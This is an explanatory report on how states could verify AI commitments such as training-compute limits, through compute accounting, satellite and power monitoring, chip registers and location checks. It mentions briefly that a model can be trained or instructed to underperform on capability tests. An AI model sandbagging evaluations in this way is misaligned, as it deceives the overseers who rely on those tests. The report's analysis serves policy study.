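# Verifying AI commitments between states: choosing the technologies and the auditor

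## What it means to verify an AI commitment, and who could do it

Verifying an AI commitment means that one state checks whether another is keeping a promise about how it builds or uses artificial intelligence. The promise might limit the size of AI systems, require testing before release, or govern their use in war. The practice comes from arms control, where governments have spent decades learning to count missiles and account for uranium in countries they do not trust.

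Interest in extending verification to AI rose in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the technology, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, argued that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks. So far, the two governments have agreed only to talks, an alert channel and an understanding about military decisions.

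### Models, chips and compute

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training. The program makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures its error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Training repeats this over trillions of words for the largest models. Once training ends, anyone who holds the weights can run the model on new inputs. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a company with many users still needs a great many chips to run its trained models.

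Compute is the amount of calculation used in training and running AI models. One can count it in arithmetic operations or in chip-days, where a chip-day is one AI chip working for one day. AI chips are processors that their makers design for training and running models. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could do about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day if it never had to wait for data, but real workloads reach only part of that.

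Large-scale AI leaves physical traces because developers install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power lines and cooling plant. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could compel the owner of a known site to produce logs of its use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, builds its proposals on the same fact. AI development needs data, algorithms and chips, and chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects.

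A satellite can find a building and help an analyst estimate its power supply, but it cannot distinguish a chip that is training a forbidden model from one that is forecasting the weather. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn from outside what other states compute. They also assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread one training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly raise what a given quantity of compute can achieve. If either assumption is correct, a rule that covers only the largest data centres will miss a growing share of the computing that matters.

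### Proving, checking and punishing

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The party that must show compliance is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is both. Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which the prover reports what AI chips and data centres it has and what it uses them for. The verifier can't treat the declaration as proof, but can test it. If the agreement requires a full list and satellite images show a data centre that is missing from it, the omission is already a breach, whatever the chips inside are used for.

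States can do some of this checking without permission, using their own satellites, sensors and signals collection to watch others from outside their territory. Arms controllers call these tools national technical means. Cooperative verification requires the prover to admit people or equipment, or at least hand over records. AI verification has to rely mostly on cooperation because outsiders can see a building but not the calculations run inside it.

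Verification ends in a finding that the prover complied, broke the rule, or left the matter unclear. Enforcement is how the other states respond to a breach, whether by imposing sanctions, withdrawing from the agreement, or doing nothing. Good verification does not guarantee enforcement, because governments that catch a breach may decide that the relationship matters more. Verification still has value when no court can enforce the agreement. Harack and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat when neither can see the other's move. If each can see the other's conduct in time to react, each can offer to hold back for as long as the other does, and a cheater gains only the lead it builds before detection.

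Four kinds of auditor could do the checking:

- The other state, which sends its own staff and equipment to inspect its rival (bilateral inspection).
- An international organisation, which inspects on behalf of all the members, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.
- A private auditor, a firm or institute that examines a developer's records, models or data centres.
- A national regulator, which checks the companies in its own country while the other states check the regulator (indirect verification).

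An international organisation and an independent private auditor are both third parties, neither the prover nor its rival. The choice among the four affects competence and cost, and it also determines who can see the prover's secrets.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) how the need to protect secrets can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose two states would each prefer a mutual limit to an unrestrained race. Neither will sign unless it can detect cheating by the other, so each has to show that it is complying, which reveals other information too. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where the base is and how its owner guards it, and a rival could use that knowledge to plan an attack.

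The verifier needs a minimum level of transparency, the floor *f*, to tell compliance from cheating. The prover can accept transparency only up to a ceiling, *c*, beyond which inspection makes it less safe than having no agreement. A deal is possible only if *f* ≤ *c*, and in a reciprocal agreement this must hold in both directions. If *f* is greater than *c*, the agreement fails even if both governments want it and would have kept it. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

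States sometimes narrow an agreement to what they can verify without intrusive inspections. War on the Rocks recommends the 1963 test-ban treaty as an example for anyone designing limits on AI. The negotiators had set out to ban all nuclear tests, but the treaty they signed covered the tests that states could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification.

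Transparency varies in kind as well as amount, because two methods of checking can give the verifier equal confidence while exposing quite different secrets. A new method can therefore reduce the transparency the verifier needs without asking the prover to accept more. Harack and colleagues cite the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. A prover can also increase the transparency it is able to accept, for example by keeping AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors visiting a data centre do not pass a military site on the way.

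AI makes the trade-off harsher in several ways. A model's weights are the finished product, stored as a file. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice. A missile inspector, by contrast, could not take the missile away. Algorithms are even easier to take, since the idea behind a better training method may fit on a page or in a visiting engineer's memory.

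Even a model's answers are valuable to a rival, which can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind against American models. China called the accusation groundless. Whether or not it is true, distillation matters for any commitment to test models, because a foreign examiner who may put unlimited questions to an unreleased model could use the answers to copy part of its ability.

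Military use complicates the scope of verification. The chips that run a commercial chatbot can also analyse intelligence or plan operations, and Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use them for this. To be sure that no chip trained a forbidden model, a verifier has to account for every chip, including the ones on which the prover keeps its most sensitive work. Exempting military data centres would protect those secrets, but it would also let the prover hide a forbidden training run there.

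Researchers differ on how far technology can relieve this. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They argue that AI's digital nature helps verification as well as hindering it, because cryptography lets a party prove a fact about data without disclosing the data. They expect that states could verify rules about data-centre computation within a few years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special verification hardware inside data centres and another data centre that both sides have checked and trust. Shih and colleagues are more guarded. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. The optimistic estimate is a forecast about engineering, and governments are least likely to allow the first trials of a new device at the sites that most need checking.

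### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, using verification to make up for the lack of trust. As of December 2026, neither government has accepted any limit on training.

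In an earlier agreement on AI, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggested building on that agreement with an official dialogue on military AI. Donald Trump and Xi discussed a broader AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides then held AI talks alongside their trade consultations in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

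Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the official commitment. The White House published the American text as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council published the Chinese text. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both, which match closely. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, although the American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. They differ slightly on timing, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.

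Bessent described the purpose more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that he did not commit to slowing development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

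Public reports do not make clear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a caption describing the round as set for November. A session may have gone ahead without publicity.

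The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced on CNBC on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also a Reuters report, he first says that humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first rule but might not fall under the second. The report includes no joint text that would settle which rule was agreed, and eight days later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

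The wording that the two governments or their officials have made public contains no verification clause for any of these commitments. The dialogue hardly needs one, since both sides will know whether they met. But a state keeps its promise on the incident channel by reporting its own accidents, and its partner has no agreed way to discover an unreported one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wanted the November round to settle which incidents states must report, how quickly, and what happens to a state that fails to do so. Enforcing such a rule would require a way to detect the failure.

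Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a fair case to Lim and Kok for starting with the modest design. He said an alert channel does not require the two states to trust each other first, only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. But earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

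The military understanding would be the hardest of the three to check. Verifying whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it would require knowing what happened inside a command post, and Harack and colleagues single out AI-enabled weapons as the area where acceptable verification is extremely difficult to design. In the same week, the United States pursued another of its aims without needing China's consent. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

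## Turning a commitment into claims that can be checked

An inspector cannot check whether a human took part in every major military operation until the two governments define a major operation, say what the human has to do, and agree what record the decision should leave. Most political commitments on AI start out without such definitions. States first have to restate the promise as a technical rule, meaning a condition someone can measure, and then break the rule into factual claims a verifier can test one at a time. They choose instruments and inspectors afterwards, because each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

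Harack and colleagues count an agreement as verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence that the verifier could in principle obtain. A state's declaration that it has no hostile intentions for its AI leaves no such evidence, though it may still help to build a norm. A rule about where chips are and what they compute is verifiable in theory, and the remaining problem is how to obtain the evidence in practice.

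### From a promise to a technical rule

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) express a wide range of promises as rules on models, data and training code. A promise to stop developing a dangerous model becomes a ban on any new model that performs better and has a suspect training history. A promise to share a model abroad becomes a claim that the answers foreign users receive really come from that model. Limits on military AI could become limits on training with weapons data, although small models, which the RAND methods do not cover, may be enough for narrow military tasks. Another possible rule, from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is that developers keep their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in a form that people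 can monitor.

Laws and treaty proposals most often use a limit on training compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that states might ideally allow a dangerous project to proceed only with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe. The science behind such arguments is too immature to write into a rule, so they use the size of the training run as a stand-in for its risk.

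In an example with invented figures, a state declares 1,000,000 AI chips at 50 sites and promises not to carry out any training run above 10^27 operations without prior tests. That limit is 100 times the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities".

Two methods of estimating the size of a run appear in Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. The other method works from the model. Processing one token, a word or fragment of a word, takes about two operations for each active weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Total compute is therefore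 roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, within about 6% of a much more detailed calculation. A run of 10^27 operations is some 26 times larger. It could, for instance, train a model with 2 trillion active weights on 83 trillion tokens.

The illustrative promise still has gaps that a cheater could exploit. A developer might train a model in several stages, each below the limit, and call them separate runs. Erben and colleagues would close that gap by counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the weights of a released model, with exceptions only on clear criteria. "Prior tests" is also ambiguous, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. One rule in the RAND paper has developers test a model at regular intervals of training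 compute. Under a similar rule here, the developer would stop before reaching 10^27 operations, test the partly trained model, and resume training only once the tests were complete. Negotiators would still have to agree on which results, if any, should block the rest of the run.

### The four claims

Baker and colleagues took a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material and reworked it for AI. A state complies with a rule on large-scale AI if four claims are true:

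- Its reports of its declared work are accurate.
- The declared work has the properties that the rule requires.
- Its declared chips do no undeclared work.
- It has no large clusters of chips that it has failed to declare.

These claims cover every large use of compute, because a chip is either declared or not, and a declared chip does either declared or undeclared work. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A developer who fine-tunes a small model, or runs a few copies of a powerful one, falls outside the framework. Baker and colleagues see this exclusion partly as protection against government overreach, but they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

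The illustrative state could break its promise by making any of the four claims false. It could train a forbidden model and report the work as weather simulation. It could accurately report a run of 2 × 10^27 operations but skip the required tests. It could log a block of chips as idle while they trained the model, or it could put the chips in an undeclared 51st data centre. An undeclared cluster could also occupy a hall in a data centre the inspectors already know about.

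Evidence for one claim does little to support another. For example, rerunning a declared job can show that it was reported accurately, but it cannot reveal a building full of chips somewhere else.

### The weakest claim sets the strength of the whole

A state that means to cheat needs only one way to avoid detection. If the verifier would catch a false report nine times in ten but a hidden site only twice in ten, a rational cheat builds the hidden site, and the whole arrangement is only about as effective as the search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is only as robust as its weakest check. Further spending on the other three checks therefore adds almost nothing. A negotiator who hears of an impressive new device should ask which claim it supports and how well the parties can check the others.

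The argument assumes that a cheating government cares only about getting caught. But a secret data centre costs far more than a false log entry, and a government might accept a somewhat higher risk of discovery to avoid the expense. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and name a more serious exception, in which several small violations add up to a large one.

In the illustrative state, a forbidden 90-day training run needs about 129,000 chips. The state could report false work on 43,000, log another 43,000 as idle, and keep the last 43,000 at an undeclared site. Each group equals 4.3% of the declared stock, so a verifier who dismisses discrepancies below 5% would clear the state on all three claims while the run went ahead. This evasion works only if the state can train one model across scattered groups of chips, as Harack and colleagues assume.

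Baker and colleagues propose a buffer: if two kinds of violation can combine, the verifier should look for half the forbidden amount in each, a third if three can combine, and so on. For the illustrative state, which has three ways to divert chips, an even split means the verifier would have to notice anything above 4.3% on each. Splitting a violation does not always help a cheating state, because it gives the verifier three chances to find something, and one discovery may prompt a search that uncovers the others.

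### Why it is harder to show that something was not done

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but Harack and colleagues point out that proving it lacks one is much harder, because a failed demonstration may only mean that the state did not try. The four claims show the same asymmetry. The illustrative state can show that it tested a particular model by producing the model and the test results. To show that it trained no other model above the limit, it has to account convincingly for everything else its chips did and show that it has no undeclared chips.

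It is therefore easier to verify a promise to do something than a promise not to. Baker and colleagues note that a state making a positive claim about how it used its compute can skip some of the four checks. If the state in the example had promised only to test one named model, its partners would have little reason to look for hidden data centres.

Because a state has a finite stock of chips, a verifier can check a promise to refrain by accounting for how those chips were used. A chip that spends a day on one job cannot spend the same day at full speed on another, so any chip-day the verifier can match to permitted work was not used for forbidden work. If the unexplained chip-days are too few for a violation, the state has kept its promise. Arms controllers account for uranium in a similar way, which they call material accountancy. Scher and Thiergart describe the AI version, compute accounting,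 in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They add that this last step is far from trivial for most ways of classifying what chips are doing.

Compute accounting cannot rule out chips that were never counted. Secret production would make the starting total wrong, although Harack and colleagues observe that money and skilled people committed to known factories are not available for secret ones. Public information does not yet provide a complete count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps data centres from satellite images and other open sources, estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

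### How exact the accounts have to be

Suppose each chip in the illustrative state performs 10^15 useful operations a second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. A run of 10^27 operations then takes 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 11.6 million chip-days. The number of chips needed depends on how long the state is willing to wait.

| Length of the run | Chips needed | Share of the 1,000,000 declared |
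|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 193,000 | 19% |
| 90 days | 129,000 | 13% |
| 120 days | 96,000 | 10% |
| 365 days | 32,000 | 3% |

Over 90 days the declared chips supply 90 million chip-days, enough for seven forbidden runs with some left over. To rule out even one, the verifier has to account for more than 87% of the total. Erben and colleagues write that developers usually train their largest models for two to four months, and report a common belief that no run will ever last longer than a year. But a government evading a treaty has a reason to train more slowly than a company racing to market. To rule out a run lasting a full year, the verifier must account for about 97% of the chip-days available in that year.

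Those percentages leave less room for error than they seem to, because chips training language models typically achieve anywhere from 20% to 60% of their peak speed. A state could therefore hide computation by reporting that its jobs ran less efficiently than they did. For example, a state might report that its declared jobs filled 60% of its chip time, running at 30% of peak speed. If they really ran at 40%, they needed only three-quarters of that time. The remaining quarter is 15% of the state's total capacity, more than a forbidden 90-day run requires, even though every declared job was genuine. The verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

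Existing ways of measuring training compute were not designed for verification between states. Erben and colleagues found that the hardware method and the formula can disagree by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. They suggest that enforcers of the EU law treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A regulator may find that margin tolerable if it can demand further documents from a company. The margin would be useless between rival states, since a run five times over the limit could pass as one just below it.

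*Flop Around and Find Out* tested how accurately an outsider could estimate the size of simulated training runs from signals such as power draw, without seeing the code. The median error was 10.4% on honest workloads. It rose to about 25% when the author played a dishonest developer, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The experiment used two Nvidia chips several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work at a site with 20,000 modern ones.

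The effect of an error this size depends on what the verifier is measuring. For a single known run, it mainly shifts the limit. If readings can fall 41% short, a run of 1.7 × 10^27 operations can look like one of 10^27, so a cautious verifier would investigate anything that reads above 5.9 × 10^26, even though this would bother some honest developers. In an account of the whole fleet, an error can hide a run entirely. Overstating permitted work by a quarter of total capacity would hide 22.5 million chip-days, almost enough for two forbidden runs. Random errors across hundreds of jobs would partly cancel out, but a cheating state would push them all in the same direction.

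### Which agreements states could verify

Compute limits are only one thing states might agree on. Harack and colleagues sorted the possible agreements into five families and judged whether states could verify an example of each in 2025, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They rated two kinds of regulation separately.

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
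|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Fund a joint international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data-centre computations | No | Yes |
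| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Joint projects rate well because their institutions normally keep members informed. Transfers depend on whether the sender can accept the risk that the recipient misuses what it receives, and better instruments would reduce that risk only a little. The example state's promise falls under the rules on data-centre computations, where the rating moves from "no" to "yes", but this forecast assumes that governments want the result enough to pay for it.

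Other experts are less sure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reported estimates for verification hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also listed the amount of compute and its division between training and use among the things verifiers could check now or soon, which seems more hopeful than the "no" from Harack and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about who is being checked. A cooperative company can show an auditor how it divides its chips, but the Board accepts that rivals who don't trust each other would need equipment that can detect tampering. The Board was also clear that no outside party can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, so a rule about a model's goals or knowledge would be a poor choice for a treaty.

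Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verifying claims. Judging by the labels, these rely respectively on people with access, technical evidence about the computation, and the physical systems it runs on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had earlier made a similar division into audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to its own use, and protection for whistleblowers. Shih and colleagues call their three approaches complementary, which fits the weakest-link argument. For example, a proof that a declared job ran as reported does not help find a hidden cluster, and an engineer who knows about the cluster may not know how many operations a run took.

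### When a state keeps the rule and the purpose fails

The parties may be no safer even if a verifier confirms all four claims. Suppose a developer in the illustrative state finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of ability. A model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 operations now takes 9 × 10^26, which is below the limit. The developer can train it without tests and without breaking any rule, even though the limit was meant to catch models this capable.

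Erben and colleagues describe several routes to this result besides better algorithms. Developers can improve an existing model through further training that takes comparatively little computation, or let a smaller model spend more computation on each answer. They can also train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and an account of the new model's training may leave out the computation used to train the older one. Baker and colleagues accept the general point. They say verification can establish that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations, but a separate analysis has to show that staying below that number prevents the harm.

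States could add a rule based on a model's capabilities, as EU law does by letting regulators designate a model on grounds other than compute. However, a developer can train or instruct a model to underperform on capability tests. The other remedy is to lower the compute limit as methods improve, but Erben and colleagues would do this only as a last resort, because a lower limit also catches many older and less capable models.

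It would also make the accounting much harder. If the illustrative state's limit fell to 10^26 operations, a forbidden 90-day run would need only 12,900 chips, or 1.3% of those declared. The share would be the same if the limit did not change but the state's stock grew to ten million chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely under such pressure. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

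## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

The hardest of the four claims to check is that a state has no undeclared large clusters of chips. The verifier can test the other three at sites it already knows about, but to test this one it has to search a whole country for clusters that may not exist. Finding none proves little if the search methods were weak.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), published in July by the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how far such a search can go. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) The study starts from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. A verifier must therefore prevent violations on chips it already monitors, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that their owners have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten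 sorted the measures in eight published proposals by these three tasks and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better algorithms keep reducing the size of the installation needed for a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure installations in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and allow roughly a kilowatt of power for each. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, so it can represent one chip in the illustrative state. The 129,000 chips needed for a forbidden 90-day run would therefore draw about 129 megawatts (MW).

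### What satellite images show

A state can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission, and commercial satellites now show details smaller than a metre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such images to check what states report about their nuclear sites and to plan inspections. Satellite imaging needs no new technology, and the main expense is paying analysts.

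What distinguishes a data centre from the air is its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
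| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A site with 10,000 chips may cover only 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

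The evidence for that figure is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness and add that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Scher and Thiergart, who are more cautious, think that searching for buildings might be effective if the agreement concerned sites with more than 50,000 chips, but doubt that an image could show whether a data centre contains AI chips or ordinary servers.

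An agreement could avoid that last difficulty by requiring states to declare every data centre above 10 MW, whatever it is used for. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number worldwide at 335 to 1,325, but probably left out some in China. Analysts could work through a list of that length. The same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and a search for sites that small would also have to cover millions of ordinary buildings with similar power demand.

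These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask, but they accept that a state could put a data centre underground or disguise its cooling. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a suspected state can close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a verifier could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

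In the illustrative state, satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding a single hidden site with 129,000 chips, but not the same chips spread over many sites below 10 MW. Satellite images would be nearly useless for enforcing a stricter limit on training, such as the one in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size takes 129 chips 90 days.

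### Power, trade and money

A second signal is electricity use, because a data centre draws a steady load around the clock while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the energy a site receives to estimate roughly how much computation it could perform. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so a steady load can help analysts find sites to investigate but cannot identify what is there. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, the largest drawing up to 500 MW.

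Access to the figures is a greater obstacle. Grid data usually come from the utility, so a foreign state needs cooperation or espionage to get them. A site with its own generators may not appear in the data. Power data are most useful alongside images. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as a factory deserves a closer look.

Trade records reveal chips in transit. If a country imports far more AI chips than its known data centres can hold, some of them have gone elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues compare this with Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks the buyers of exported American arms before and after delivery. Banks could also report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. Governments could start both quickly, using existing offices. Neither method would reveal chips that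 a state made for itself, and front companies can obscure who is buying.

In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to an NBC News report relayed by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for the H100, that sum would buy at most 83,000 chips, and fewer once the other expensive parts in servers are counted. If the charges are accurate, one smuggling network moved a substantial fraction of the chips that a forbidden training run in the example would need. Investigators eventually found the network, but a verifier needs to find diverted chips before they have finished a training run.

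Most chips can already be traced to their owners through public records, though not to their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole, and the rest were attributed to smaller companies or had no known owner. They guess that further work would leave about a million chips unexplained, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not reassuring, because a cluster of that size would be at least as large as the illustrative state's entire declared stock.

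Locating chips is harder than naming their owners. In the data behind the July study, Epoch AI traced only 15% of the chips to identified facilities. Its December figure was 46%, which suggests that open mapping is improving quickly, although that figure is a share of computing capacity rather than of chips.

### Registers and chain of custody

A verifier can start from the chips instead of the buildings if the other state consents. Scher and Thiergart recommend this because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and because developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites. But very few companies control the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the chips' finest features.

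A chip register lists every AI chip with its identity number, owner and location. Operators update it whenever they sell or move a chip, and inspectors visit a random sample to check whether the chips are at their listed locations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could have a register working in under a year.

If suppliers' records show that 1,129,000 chips have reached the illustrative state but it declares 1,000,000, the verifier knows that 129,000 are missing without having found any hidden buildings. The state might explain that the missing chips wore out or were sold abroad, so the records have to follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, which is called chain of custody. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the owners and locations of random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives, perhaps with cameras and identity marks that are hard to forge.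 They would consider exempting people who own only a few chips.

Tracking each chip individually is probably the strongest check available for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that it would keep working even if states lowered the compute limit, because it doesn't depend on the size of a building. Small thefts in transit would matter more under a lower limit, but there is no point at which the method suddenly fails. A state could try to evade it by building a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking the essential chipmaking machinery could prevent it for years.

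Existing chips are the weak point of a custody system. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that they knew of no central tracking of the millions already in use, and a system that began now would miss any that their owners did not declare. If the system works, no new chips can join that hidden stock, so the search is needed mainly in the first years of an agreement. The hidden chips would become a smaller share of the world's total as factories make more, but they would still perform as many operations as before, and better algorithms would get more out of each operation.

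Some of the drawbacks of a register are political. Foreign inspectors would need to enter some of the most valuable factories in the world, and every large owner would have to disclose its holdings. Baker and colleagues think that states can tolerate the disclosure, because the location of a data centre is much less useful to a rival than the models inside it. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

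### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help to show where it is. In the most discussed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a private key (a secret number that identifies it), and the server measures the delay. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Servers in several places can therefore narrow down the region where the chip is.

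The method is cheap to run and reveals little beyond a chip's rough position. It cannot locate a chip that is disconnected from the network, although the verifier has reason to ask about a chip that stops answering. The more serious weakness is that a state could extract the chip's key and have another device answer from the declared location while the real chip worked elsewhere.

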